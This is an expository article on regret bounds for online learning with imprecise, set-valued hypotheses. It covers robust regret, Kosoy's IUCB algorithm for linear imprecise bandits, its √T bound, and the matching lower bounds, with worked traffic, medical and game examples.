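# Regret bounds for online decision-making with imprecise hypotheses, and whether Bayesian agents inherit them

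## What a regret bound means when a hypothesis is a set of distributions

Online decision-making is the branch of learning theory that studies problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an action, sees an outcome and collects a reward, without knowing beforehand how actions lead to outcomes. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds, where each action, or "arm", is a machine to play. The usual measure of performance is regret, which is the reward a well-informed player could expect minus the reward the learner can expect. A regret bound is a theorem that limits a learning algorithm's regret whatever the odds are, as long as certain assumptions hold.

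A classical hypothesis assigns one probability distribution over outcomes to each action. An imprecise hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to each action and leaves open which one will govern the outcome on any given occasion. Vanessa Kosoy and several collaborators have built a learning theory on such hypotheses, called infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Kosoy's research agenda on AI alignment (*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*). *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced the bandit version, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended it to general classes of hypotheses. In this literature, "imprecise", "robust" and "multivalued" mean the same thing.

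### The repeated game

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, set out the game as follows. Before play starts, an adversary, "nature", fixes one hypothesis from a class that the learner knows. The learner also knows the reward function and the number of rounds, T, but not which hypothesis nature fixed. Then, on each round:

1. The learner picks an action.
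2. Nature picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that action.
3. Nature draws an outcome from this distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives a reward, which is a known function of the action and the outcome.

This is useful even if the world is not hostile. Kosoy treats the adversary mainly as a metaphor for features of the world that are hard or impossible to model. In Kosoy's toy example, a city sets the durations of its traffic lights each day and counts the trips on three roads: one from a residential district to the beach, one from the same district to the cinema, and one that crosses both. The true hypothesis fixes the expected number of trips on the crossing road and the expected total of beach and cinema trips, but not the split between the two. Nature chooses that split in step 2, and it may depend on the weather, the films showing,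 or the light settings themselves.

### Realizability, and a weaker substitute

Classical regret bounds usually assume realizability, which means that the learner's hypothesis class contains an exact description of the environment. An example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows how a Bayesian predictor can fail without this assumption. The predictor treats coin flips as independent, with a fixed unknown bias, and starts with all biases equally likely. Its probability of heads on the next flip is therefore (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). Suppose the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After seven flips, the predictor gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next eight flips are all tails. After fifteen, it gives tails a probability of about 0.65, but the next sixteen are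 all heads. The errors continue indefinitely, in longer stretches each time.

Realizability looks nearly impossible for an agent in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy argue that an exact Markovian description of the world would need an astronomically large state space, and that the world's computational complexity is far beyond that of any agent inside it. Realizability is even harder to achieve when the world contains other learners. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game and each assumes that the other's strategy lies in some class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that a strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it. If Bob plays such a strategy, none of Alice's hypotheses describes it.

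With a partial specification, the class only needs to contain a set-valued hypothesis wide enough that the environment never leaves it. It doesn't need to contain the environment itself. The beach-goers can follow any rule, even one too complicated for the learner to represent, as long as the expected totals hold every day. This is still an assumption, and if the expected total of leisure trips drifts from season to season, the hypothesis is false and a bound that relied on it no longer applies.

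Widening a hypothesis's sets of distributions far enough always makes it true. The hypothesis that allows every distribution for every action is true of every environment, but it is nearly useless because it guarantees only the worst reward. Since widening the sets makes a hypothesis easier to satisfy but can lower the reward it guarantees, the definition of regret has to account for that guaranteed reward.

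### Robust regret

A credal set is a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. Kosoy notes that replacing a set by its closed convex hull leaves every worst-case expectation unchanged, so requiring the set to be closed and convex loses no generality.

This theory values an option by its worst-case expectation, which Kosoy motivates with the Ellsberg paradox. An urn holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. If a credal set represents this ignorance by letting the chance of red lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet that pays $100 on red is worth $40, and so is the same bet on black. With an urn known to hold 50 of each, either bet is worth $50. People in experiments usually value the bets on the unknown urn lower. No single prior can reproduce that pattern, because under any prior the values of the red and black bets on one urn must sum to $100.

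A crisp hypothesis M is a map that assigns to each action a a credal set M(a). An environment θ is a rule that takes the history h so far and an action a, and returns one distribution θ(h)(a) over outcomes. The environment is consistent with M, in symbols θ ⊨ M, if θ(h)(a) lies in M(a) for every history and every action. M is then a true hypothesis. The reward that action a guarantees under M is

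$$f^M(a) = \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}[r(a,o)],$$

and the maximin value of M is the largest such guarantee, max f^M. A player who knew M, but not nature's choices, could secure this much per round by repeating the best action. Appel and Kosoy define the regret of a learner π against M over T rounds as

$$\mathrm{REG}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta \models M} \Big( T \cdot \max f^M - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \bowtie \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t, o_t)\Big] \Big),$$

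where the expectation runs over the histories that θ and π produce together. This is robust regret. (Kosoy's thesis defines the same quantity, but writes N for the number of rounds and θ for the hypothesis.)

The maximum ranges over a very large set of environments, and a regret bound must hold in all of them. Nature may change its choice from round to round, so the environment need not be stationary. The choice may also depend on everything the learner has done, so the environment need not be oblivious. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that an adversary who knows the learner's algorithm may hold back harm for a while if this teaches the learner a wrong lesson that leads to greater harm later.

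The regret theorems of Kosoy, Appel and Pathak concern only crisp hypotheses, so they do not cover infra-Bayesianism in full generality. Infra-Bayesianism also defines objects more general than credal sets. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory sequence, introduces these in its fifth part as "contributions" and "supracontributions". *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses them for Newcomb-like decision problems, in which a predictor anticipates the agent's choice.

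### A safe arm and an uncertain one

Suppose there are two arms and 1,000 rounds. The safe arm always pays 0.5. The true hypothesis M guarantees only that the uncertain arm's expected payoff is at least 0.7 on every round, whatever has happened before. The maximin value is the higher of the two guarantees, 0.7 per round, so the benchmark for the whole game is 700.

Suppose the learner always plays the uncertain arm. If nature pays 0.7 on average, the learner's expected reward is 700 and its regret in that environment is zero. If nature pays 0.9 on average, the expected reward is 900 and the regret is 700 − 900 = −200.

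Robust regret in a single environment (the quantity inside the brackets of the formula, and the version that Kosoy and Pathak use) can therefore be negative, by an amount that grows in proportion to T, when the environment is more favorable than the hypothesis guarantees. The maximum over all consistent environments cannot be negative, because one of those environments responds to each action with the worst distribution in that action's credal set, and no learner can average more than the maximin value there.

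It also lets a learner give up reward needlessly without incurring regret. Consider a learner that plays the uncertain arm for 500 rounds and then switches permanently to the safe arm if its average reward so far is at least 0.9. In the kind environment, its expected reward is 450 + 250 = 700, which meets the benchmark. Its regret against M is therefore zero, even though staying with the uncertain arm would have earned it 200 more in expectation.

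Only a richer hypothesis class can rule out such behaviour. Several hypotheses can be true of one environment. If the uncertain arm in fact pays 0.9 on every round, then "at least 0.3", "at least 0.7" and "at least 0.85" are all true, with maximin values of 0.5 (from the safe arm), 0.7 and 0.85. As Appel and Kosoy observe, a learner with low regret on every hypothesis in the class must earn an average reward close to or above the highest maximin value among the true ones. Against "at least 0.85", the learner that retires early has a regret of 850 − 700 = 150, which grows in proportion to T if it always retires halfway.

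How rich the class has to be is an open question. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* argues that a learner can have low regret on its whole class and still act foolishly whenever it has good luck that no hypothesis in the class accounts for. It concludes that the general guarantees are weak so far, though better than what classical theory offers for an environment outside the class. The two-armed calculation supports the claim that they are weak, because a robust regret bound limits how far the learner can fall short of the promised reward but does not by itself ensure that it collects any surplus.

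### Other things that go by the name of regret

In a stochastic bandit, each arm has one fixed distribution. Stochastic regret over T rounds is T times the best arm's mean reward, minus the learner's expected total reward. This is robust regret when every credal set contains a single distribution, and it makes sense only while the mean rewards don't change.

Hindsight regret drops that requirement. It compares the learner with the best fixed action, judged after nature's choices are known:

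$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[\text{reward of } a \text{ on round } t] - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[\text{learner's reward on round } t].$$

Take a learner that spends its first 100 rounds on the safe arm and the remaining 900 on the uncertain one.

| Average payoff of the uncertain arm | Learner's expected total | Robust regret in this environment | Hindsight regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 throughout | 680 | 20 | 20 |
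| 0.9 throughout | 860 | −160 | 40 |
| 0.9 for 500 rounds, then 0.7 | 760 | −60 | 40 |

Hindsight regret is always at least as large as robust regret. The action that attains the maximin value earns at least that value on every round, so the best fixed action in hindsight earns at least the robust benchmark. Any algorithm with low hindsight regret therefore also has low robust regret. Such algorithms already exist for bandits with few arms. Kosoy cites adversarial algorithms whose hindsight regret grows like the square root of the product of the number of arms and T.

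With infinitely many arms, the older approach needs the reward itself to depend regularly on the arm, for instance linearly. The reward might not do so in the traffic example, since drivers might abruptly change their habits when a red light passes some threshold. Kosoy's framework requires only that the credal set depend regularly on the arm. The tradeoff is the more modest benchmark, and the framework also relies on feedback richer than the reward, such as trip counts. Kosoy warns that the regret bounds are often poor when the learner sees only the reward and each hypothesis is an inequality on its average, like "at least 0.7". Kosoy reports this from early attempts and does not spell out the argument in the thesis.

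There are two more reasons to give up the hindsight benchmark. First, in some multi-step problems, every learner's hindsight regret is exponential in the length of an episode, a result that Appel and Kosoy cite in favour of the maximin benchmark. The second reason concerns what the benchmark means when nature reacts to the learner. The sum for a fixed action uses nature's responses to the learner's actual actions, not the responses it would have made if the learner had always played that fixed action. A comment under *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* calls this a hidden assumption of obliviousness.

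A guarantee can bound any of these quantities for every hypothesis in a class. Bayesian regret instead averages over the class with a prior, so a bound on it is a weaker guarantee.

### Reading the rates

Regret bounds describe how regret grows with T, up to constant factors. For large T, O(√T) regret is at most some constant times √T, and Ω(√T) regret is at least some constant times √T. The tilde in Õ(√T) means the bound also omits logarithmic factors.

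With rewards between 0 and 1, regret over T rounds cannot exceed T, so a bound proportional to T may be uninformative. If the bound grows more slowly than T, the bound on the average shortfall per round goes to zero as T increases. The learner has then learned in the sense that, in the long run, it earns at least about as much per round as a player who knew the true hypothesis from the start could guarantee. The exponent of T determines how fast the bound on the shortfall per round shrinks. Halving it takes four times as many rounds under a √T regret bound and eight times as many under one of order T^(2/3).

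The suppressed constants can be large. For stochastic bandits with K arms and rewards between −1 and 1, Kosoy quotes an upper bound of 8√(KT ln T) + 3K for a standard algorithm, and a lower bound of √(KT)/10 on the worst-case regret of any algorithm. The rates agree up to a logarithmic factor, but with two arms and 10,000 rounds the upper bound is about 3,440 and the lower bound is about 14.

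## Linear imprecise bandits: the algorithm and its square-root bound

A learner with infinitely many arms cannot try each one, so it has to learn about some arms from the outcomes of others. In an ordinary linear bandit, each arm is a vector, and its mean reward is the inner product of that vector with a fixed unknown vector, so estimating the unknown vector gives an estimate for every arm. Kosoy's 2024 thesis moves this linear structure from the reward to the credal sets. A hypothesis is a system of linear equations that the expected outcome must satisfy on every round, and nature may do anything that satisfies them. The thesis gives an algorithm, IUCB (for "imprecise upper confidence bound"), whose robust regret grows like √T up to logarithmic factors.

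### Two examples

In the traffic example, an arm consists of four durations: the red and green times that beach drivers face where their road meets the crossing road, $u_b$ and $g_b$, and the same for cinema drivers, $u_c$ and $g_c$. The outcome consists of the day's trips to the beach, to the cinema and along the crossing road, $o_b$, $o_c$ and $o_x$, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A driver meets a red light with probability equal to the fraction of the time that it is red, and then waits for half its duration on average. Drivers on the crossing road have red whenever the others have green. The reward is minus the total waiting time:

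$$r(a,o) = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{u_b^2\, o_b + g_b^2\, o_x}{u_b+g_b} + \frac{u_c^2\, o_c + g_c^2\, o_x}{u_c+g_c}\right).$$

A hypothesis consists of two constants, p and s:

$$M_{p,s}(a) = \{\mu : \mathbb{E}_\mu[o_x] = p,\ \ \mathbb{E}_\mu[o_b + o_c] = s\}.$$

Suppose, for example, that each light's full cycle lasts one minute, p = 0.4 and s = 0.8. If every light is red for half the cycle, the expected total wait is ½(0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.2, however the drivers divide between beach and cinema. If beach drivers instead have red for a third of the cycle and cinema drivers for nine tenths, the expected total wait falls to about 0.135 when everyone goes to the beach but rises to about 0.415 when everyone goes to the cinema. No setting guarantees an expected total wait below 0.2, so the maximin value is −0.2.

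A stochastic bandit cannot represent the problem because the split between beach and cinema has no fixed distribution. Methods for adversarial bandits don't help either, because the drivers' response need not vary regularly with the lights.

The traffic example is easy in one respect, because the two unknown totals show up in the data whatever the city and the drivers do. Kosoy's peer-reviewed 2025 version of the work adds a medical example in which some unknowns may never show up. Each month, a doctor chooses the doses of several medicines for a patient who may have any combination of three symptoms, A, B and C. The probability of symptom A after treatment a is f(a) + zg(a), where the functions f and g are known from studies but the number z is unknown and depends on the patient. The probability of symptom C has the same form, with a separate unknown number for each of the four combinations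 of A and B. Symptom B can depend on the patient's history in any way. If B never occurs, the doctor never finds out how likely C is when B is present.

### What the four assumptions exclude

Kosoy represents outcomes as vectors in a compact convex set D. With finitely many possible outcomes, as in the medical example, D is the simplex of probability distributions over them, and each actual outcome is a corner of the simplex. One coordinate equals 1 in every vector, so that a linear equation can include a constant term.

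The first assumption is that a credal set depends only on expected outcomes. For each arm there is a closed convex subset K⁺(a) of D such that

$$M(a) = \{\mu : \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}[o] \in K^+(a)\}.$$

This excludes hypotheses about the variance or shape of a distribution unless the outcome includes extra coordinates. If the learner records a reward t as the vector (1, t, t²), a statement about the expected square of the reward becomes a statement about the expected outcome.

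The second assumption is more restrictive. It requires K⁺(a) to be the whole intersection of D with a linear subspace K(a), so hypotheses can impose equations but not inequalities. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the "at least 0.7" hypothesis from the two-armed example. If the reward is the only feedback and the learner records it as a single number, a hypothesis must either fix an arm's mean reward exactly or leave it open. Recording extra coordinates again allows some hypotheses that bound the mean without fixing it. For example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the equation "the expected square of the reward is 0.25" allows any mean between −0.5 and 0.5, so it guarantees a mean of at least −0.5. Kosoy makes the second assumption only because it makes the bound much easier to derive.

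The third assumption concerns the reward, which must be convex and 1-Lipschitz in the outcome. The Lipschitz condition means that moving the outcome by some distance changes the reward by at most that distance, in a norm whose unit ball is the smallest convex set that contains both D and −D. This rules out a penalty that starts abruptly when traffic passes some level, though it permits abrupt changes in the reward as the arm varies. Convexity makes the guaranteed reward easy to express:

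$$f^M(a) = \min_{y \in K^+(a)} r(a,y).$$

If the reward is not convex, one can replace its value at each point with the lowest expected reward among all distributions whose mean is that point. The replacement is convex, never exceeds the original reward and has the same worst-case values, so a regret bound for it also holds for the original. But it may have a larger Lipschitz constant, or not be Lipschitz at all.

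The last assumption ties the hypotheses together. Each hypothesis corresponds to a vector z in a compact subset H of a space of dimension D_Z, and its equations have the form

$$K_z(a) = \{y : F(a,z,y) = 0\},$$

where F is continuous in a, linear in z for fixed y, and linear in y for fixed z. The values of F have D_W components, one for each equation. All hypotheses must impose the same number of independent equations on every arm, and the equations must always leave at least one point of D. For the traffic example, take z = (z₀, p, s) and y = (y₀, y_b, y_c, y_x), with z₀ and y₀ both equal to 1. Then

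$$F(a,z,y) = \big(z_0 y_x - p\,y_0,\ \ z_0(y_b+y_c) - s\,y_0\big),$$

so D_Z = 3 and D_W = 2. A class of unrelated hypotheses, with no common description by a few numbers, has a very large D_Z and gets a correspondingly poor bound.

### How IUCB works

IUCB keeps a confidence set C of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. For an arm a and an average outcome ȳ, let V(a, ȳ) be the set of vectors z whose equations ȳ satisfies exactly on that arm. A hypothesis far from V(a, ȳ) fits the average badly. (Kosoy measures this distance, d, in a slightly larger vector space than the one that contains the hypotheses, for technical reasons.) The algorithm also has a parameter η, which sets how much noise it tolerates. It runs in cycles:

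1. At the start, C contains the whole class H.
2. The learner finds the hypothesis in C with the highest maximin value, and the arm that attains this value.
3. It plays this arm repeatedly and keeps the average ȳ of the outcomes since the cycle began. It stops after τ rounds, as soon as
$$\sqrt{\tau}\cdot\max_{z\in C} d\big(z, V(a,\bar y)\big) \ge 2(D_Z+1)\,\eta.$$
4. It removes from C every hypothesis whose distance from V(a, ȳ) is more than η/√τ, and returns to step 2.

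The noise in an average of τ outcomes is of order 1/√τ, so η/√τ in step 4 is an error margin. Under the stopping rule, the learner plays the same arm until some hypothesis in C is at least 2(D_Z + 1) margins away from the average. The update then shrinks C by a large factor in at least one direction. If every remaining hypothesis continues to fit the average well, the learner keeps playing that arm.

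The learner needs no prior over H, and the bound holds separately for each hypothesis in the class. In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, the post that announced the thesis, Kosoy gives this as the reason for calling the bandits "imprecise" rather than "infra-Bayesian".

### Optimism about a constraint

Many bandit algorithms choose the arm that looks best under the most favourable hypothesis they have not yet excluded. The usual justification is that the arm either is as good as the hypothesis predicts or reveals that the hypothesis is wrong. This is less obvious with credal sets, because nature can hide the unfavourable part of a credal set indefinitely, and the learner may never reject a false hypothesis.

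A short calculation shows why this does no harm. Suppose the learner plays arm a for τ rounds because it is best under the optimistic hypothesis z, and the average outcome is ȳ. Since the reward is convex, the average reward is at least r(a, ȳ). Since the reward is 1-Lipschitz, r(a, ȳ) falls short of the reward that z guarantees by at most the distance from ȳ to K⁺_z(a). And if the true hypothesis M is still in the confidence set, the reward that z guarantees is at least max f^M, because the learner chose z for having the highest maximin value. Together these give

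$$\tau\max f^M - \sum_{\text{rounds in the cycle}} r(a,o_t)\ \le\ \tau\cdot \mathrm{dist}\big(\bar y,\ K_z^+(a)\big).$$

The learner never needs to find the true credal set. If the average outcome fits the optimistic hypothesis z, the right-hand side is close to zero, so the learner has earned at least about the true maximin value even if z is false. If the average doesn't fit, the learner may have lost reward, but it has evidence against z.

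Suppose the doctor in the medical example keeps a false, optimistic belief about how likely symptom C is when B is present. The belief is harmless if B never occurs, and if B occurs often enough to matter, the data start to contradict it. Kosoy and Pathak use the same idea in a later algorithm that learns the constraint subspace directly, where the learner can ignore any directions of the subspace that nature never uses.

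The argument requires the true hypothesis to stay in C. On every round of a cycle, the expected outcome lies in the true K(a), although nature may move it within that subspace. The deviations of the actual outcomes from the subspace therefore average out, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a concentration bound that allows each round to depend on the past, limits the distance between ȳ and the subspace. This step relies on the hypotheses being equations on expected values.

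### From one cycle to √T

Turning this argument into a bound introduces two geometric quantities. The first is S. The learner can tell from the data how far ȳ is from the plane defined by the equations of z, but the regret depends on how far ȳ is from the part of the plane inside D. These distances are comparable if the plane cuts through D steeply, but if it only grazes D, a point of D can be very close to the plane and still far from the part inside D. For example, if a line touches a disc of radius 1 at one point, a point on the disc's edge can be 0.005 from the line but 0.1 from the point of contact.

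Kosoy measures this with the "sine" of a plane B relative to D, the smallest value of the ratio

$$\frac{\mathrm{dist}(p, D)}{\mathrm{dist}(p, B\cap D)}$$

over points p that lie on B but outside D. S is the smallest sine over all arms and all hypotheses. For any point y of D, the distance from y to B ∩ D is at most (1/S + 1) times its distance to B.

The second quantity, R, converts noise in the outcomes into noise in the space of hypotheses. If the average outcome is at a distance δ from the true hypothesis's plane, then the true hypothesis's vector is at most Rδ away from V(a, ȳ). The error margin must allow for this, so η has to be proportional to R. R is the largest norm of any vector in H, where the norm of z is the largest size of F(a, z, y) as a ranges over the arms and y over the unit ball. Kosoy measures the size of a value of F by the smallest change in y that could produce it,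 under whichever arm and hypothesis make this change largest. R is therefore large when one hypothesis's equations are much more sensitive to changes in the outcome than another's. Multiplying a vector z by a constant doesn't change its equations but can change R, so one should choose the scaling that makes R smallest.

The rest of the proof bounds the number of high-regret cycles. Each one cuts the volume of the confidence set's convex hull by a fraction of at least 1/e², or about 13.5%. When the set becomes very thin in some direction, the proof drops that direction and continues in one dimension fewer. This limits the number of high-regret cycles to roughly D_Z² times a logarithm. By the stopping rule, a cycle of length τ adds at most about 8(1/S + 1)(D_Z + 1)η√τ to the regret, plus the regret of its last round. Since the cycle lengths add up to at most T, the sum of √τ over k cycles is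 at most √(kT). With k of order D_Z², √k contributes one factor of D_Z to the regret bound, and the stopping rule contributes another.

The result is that IUCB, with a suitable η, satisfies

$$\mathrm{REG}(\pi,M,T) = \tilde O\!\left(R\,S^{-1} D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{T} + D_Z^2\, C\right)$$

for every hypothesis M in the class. In this formula, C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, not the confidence set. The second term comes from the last round of each costly cycle. The suitable η is proportional to R D_W^(5/6) times the square root of a logarithm in T, so the learner needs to know the horizon and a bound on R beforehand. The journal version adds a bound on the regret in a single run. With probability at least 1 − δ, this is at most

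$$\tilde O\!\left(\left(R\,S^{-1} D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6} + C\right)\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)} + D_Z^2\, C\right).$$

The number of arms does not appear in the bound. Only arms that are optimal under some hypothesis matter, because IUCB never plays any others and the benchmark doesn't depend on them. The exponent 5/6 comes from a general theorem about how well ‖·‖₁ can approximate an arbitrary norm. The proof uses this theorem to apply the concentration bound one coordinate at a time. Kosoy does not know whether D_W needs to appear. The thesis's lower bounds show that R and S must appear in some form.

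Kosoy's thesis also contains a bound that is only logarithmic in T, for problems with a positive "gap", defined differently from the usual gap. In an ordinary bandit, the gap is the difference in mean reward between the best arm and the next best, and every pull of a wrong arm adds at least this much expected regret. With imprecise hypotheses, a pull can add less regret than the difference between the two arms' guarantees. Suppose a safe arm yields 0.5 and another arm guarantees only 0.3. Nature can keep the second arm's reward at 0.49 indefinitely, so each pull adds 0.01 to the regret rather than 0.2.

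### How large S and R are

For a ball of radius 1 and a plane at a distance h from its centre, the sine is at least √(1 − h²). It is 1 for a plane through the centre, at least 0.8 for h = 0.6 and at least 0.14 for h = 0.99, and it reaches 0 when the plane is tangent. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for a class that contains planes arbitrarily close to tangency.

With finitely many outcomes, D is a simplex, and Kosoy gives several lower bounds on S. The sine is at least the largest probability that any permitted distribution gives its least likely outcome. This bound is weak if there are many outcomes, but much better bounds often hold for hypotheses about events. If a hypothesis fixes the probabilities of k events, and every combination of these events is possible, the sine is at least 1/k, however many outcomes there are. The sine is 1 if the hypothesis fixes the probability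 of a single event or a single conditional probability. If an outcome has several components, and the hypothesis constrains each component given the earlier ones, the sine is at least the smallest of the sines for the separate constraints.

There are similar rules for R. It is at most 2 if each hypothesis fixes the expected outcome completely and this expected outcome is an affine function of the unknown parameters. For an outcome with n components, R is at most 2n times the largest value for any one component. If there is a single equation and an invertible linear map takes hypotheses to equations on each arm, a good choice of scaling brings R down to the largest condition number of these maps. (The condition number of a map compares how much it stretches vectors in different directions.)

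For the medical example, these rules give S = 1 and R ≤ 12. Kosoy counts D_Z = 10, because each of the five unknown numbers needs a second coordinate for scale, and D_W = 5. The coefficient of √T is then about 12 × 100 × 5^(5/6), or roughly 4,600, before constants and logarithms, which make the bound larger. If the rewards span a range of 2, regret over T months cannot exceed 2T, and 4,600√T drops below that only after more than five million months. The theorem shows that a learner can eventually approach the maximin value here, but it gives no useful guarantee within a patient's lifetime, although IUCB may do much better than its bound.

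The bound is better for the traffic example. Calculating directly from the definitions gives S = 1 and R ≤ 2. With D_Z = 3 and D_W = 2, the coefficient is about 32. If the reward is rescaled to meet the Lipschitz condition and span a range of 2, the same rough calculation shows the bound beating the trivial one after about 260 days. The constants in the proof would raise this figure considerably.

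### Ordinary linear bandits as a check

Stochastic linear bandits are a special case of Kosoy's setting, so one can compare the new bound with older results. In this case, the outcome is the reward itself, between −1 and 1, and each hypothesis fixes the mean reward of arm a at the inner product a·z. Kosoy and Pathak note that such a hypothesis allows every reward distribution with that mean, including the stochastic bandit's. If nature always chooses that distribution, the learner's observations and regret are the same as in the stochastic problem.

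If the unknown vector has dimension D, then S = 1, R ≤ 2 and D_W = 1, and Kosoy sets D_Z = D. Strictly, F is linear in z only if z has one more coordinate for scale, as in the other examples, but this does not affect the rate. The theorem gives a regret bound of Õ(D²√T), while the minimax regret, which Kosoy cites from Dani and colleagues (2008), is Õ(D√T). IUCB's bound therefore has the right dependence on T but is too large by a factor of D. In a 100-dimensional problem, this makes the bound 100 times larger, so guaranteeing the same average shortfall takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

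The excess is not inherent to the stochastic problem. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (2025) presents an algorithm that attains the minimax regret with little computation when the set of arms is an ellipsoid. Kosoy lists removing the excess as an open problem. Appel and Kosoy later reduced D_Z² to D_Z with a different method, but neither they nor Kosoy's thesis gives a computationally efficient version of it. Kosoy and Pathak have since found a polynomial-time learner for a special case.

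### Finite zero-sum games

A second special case is a repeated zero-sum game in which the learner picks a row of a payoff table it does not know and an opponent picks a column. In rock-paper-scissors, any single move guarantees nothing better than a loss, while choosing among the three moves with equal probability guarantees a draw on average. The arms should therefore be mixtures of rows, so that the maximin value of a hypothesis equals the value of the game.

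Suppose there are n rows and m columns, and after each round the learner sees the opponent's column and a payoff of +1 or −1. A hypothesis is a table of expected payoffs. It specifies the expected payoff of a given mixture against each column, but not how often the opponent plays that column. This gives one linear equation per column, so D_W = m. Each column has n unknown payoffs and a coordinate for scale, so D_Z = m(n + 1). The rules for outcomes with two components (here the column and the payoff) give S = 1 and R ≤ 8. The theorem applies whatever strategy the opponent uses.

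The bound is of order n²m^(17/6)√T, up to logarithms. For rock-paper-scissors, the coefficient is about 2,900. The adversarial algorithms from the previous section have a bound of order √(nT), also up to logarithms. That bound doesn't depend on the number of columns, and the learner doesn't need to see which column the opponent chose. Kosoy makes the same comparison for an earlier study of these games by O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), whose bounds for their own algorithms are no better than the bound for Exp3, a standard adversarial algorithm. When the number of actions is small, the adversarial algorithms give the better guarantee.

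## Lower bounds and computing limits for linear bandits

IUCB's regret bound contains the factors D_Z, D_W, R and 1/S. A better algorithm might remove some of them, unless a lower bound shows that every learner's regret must grow with them. Kosoy proves three lower bounds in the thesis but does not consider how much computation a learner needs. Kosoy and Pathak do, giving a fast learner for one special case and showing that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, several slightly more general problems have no fast learner.

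### Dimension and sensitivity

The first lower bound, Ω(D_Z√T), comes from Dani and colleagues' work on ordinary linear bandits. An example shows where the factor of D_Z comes from. Suppose an arm is a list of D signs, the unknown vector has D components, each equal to +ε or −ε, and the mean reward is the inner product of the two. Each reward is +1 or −1, so a single reward is mostly noise. Changing the sign of one component changes the mean reward by 2ε, which a learner can reliably detect over T rounds only if ε is well above 1/√T. If ε is about 1/√T, the learner still has a constant fraction of the signs wrong at the end. Each wrong sign lowers the mean reward by 2ε per round, so the total regret is of order DεT, or D√T.

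The first power of D_Z is therefore unavoidable, unlike the second power in IUCB's bound, which Appel and Kosoy removed.

R can make a problem hard even when very few numbers describe the hypotheses. Suppose the arms are points on a circle, the unknown hypothesis is a point φ on the same circle, and the mean reward of arm a is

$$\mu_\varphi(a) = \frac{\Delta}{1 + M\,(1-\cos(a-\varphi))}.$$

This is a peak of height Δ at φ, and it narrows as M grows. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives an equation linear in the vector (1, cos φ, sin φ), so D_Z = 3, D_W = 1 and S = 1 for every M. But the coefficient of the reward in this equation is 1 at the peak and 1 + 2M on the opposite side of the circle, so R grows in proportion to M.

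With M = 10,000, the mean reward falls to half its peak value about 0.014 radians away from φ, so about 220 such peaks fit side by side on the circle. Pulling an arm far from the peak gives almost no information about where the peak is, so the learner is in nearly the same position as with 220 unrelated arms. Regret with K unrelated arms is at least of order √(KT). Here K grows like √M, so regret grows at least like R^(1/4)√T. Kosoy's Theorem 7.3 gives a stronger lower bound, with regret growing at least like R^(1/3). IUCB's bound is proportional to R, so the best possible exponent of R is between 1/3 and 1.

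### Near-tangency, and hypotheses that are inequalities

Theorem 7.2 of the thesis shows that a regret bound cannot do without S either. Kosoy uses it to explain why the theory of linear bandits does not simply carry over from equations to inequalities. If the outcomes form a ball of dimension D, and each hypothesis confines the expected outcome to a halfspace (everything on one side of a plane), regret can be of order

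$$T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}.$$

A search problem produces exactly this exponent. Let the outcomes form a ball of radius 1, and let the arms be the points on its surface. Under the true hypothesis, given by a direction u, the expected outcome y satisfies u·y ≤ 1 − δ, so nature may choose any expected outcome in the ball outside a thin cap around u. The reward for arm a and outcome y is −a·y, which is highest when the arm points away from the outcome.

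If a lies outside the cap, nature can choose y = a, and the learner gets −1. If the learner plays u, nature cannot get closer to u than the edge of the cap, so the learner gets at least −(1 − δ). This is the maximin value, so every round played outside the cap adds δ to the regret. The learner also learns very little from such a round, because the outcome y = a shows only that a is not in the cap.

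A cap of depth δ has an angular radius of about √(2δ), so the surface has room for δ^(−(D−1)/2) separate caps of this size, up to a constant that depends on D. If there are at least 2T caps and nature hides u in one of them at random, the learner misses that cap in all T rounds with probability at least 1/2. Nature can therefore choose δ of order T^(−2/(D−1)), which makes the regret of order δT, the expression above.

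| Dimension D of the ball | Exponent of T | Increase in rounds that halves this lower bound on the average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 6 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5.7 times |
| 10 | 7/9 ≈ 0.78 | 23 times |
| 100 | 97/99 ≈ 0.98 | about 8 × 10¹⁴ times |

The exponent is 1/2 for D = 5. For D ≤ 5, the search adds nothing to the √T regret that noise causes in ordinary linear bandits. For D > 5, no algorithm can achieve √T regret on the whole class. With 100 dimensions, the learner still improves eventually, but far too slowly for the improvement to matter.

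The example works only if the planes come closer to tangency as T increases. The plane that bounds the cap has a sine of about √(2δ), so a positive lower limit on S limits the number of possible positions of the cap. The regret from the search then stops growing with T, although it can still be very large. It is of order S^(−(D−3)), up to a constant that depends on D, and S^(−(D−3)) is ten million when S = 0.1 and D = 10.

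Nature can't hide u in this way when the hypothesis is an equation. If the hypothesis were u·y = 1 − δ, every expected outcome would lie in a small disc close to u, and the first few outcomes would reveal u's direction. With an inequality, nature can stay far from the boundary of the halfspace, where its choices carry no information about the boundary's position.

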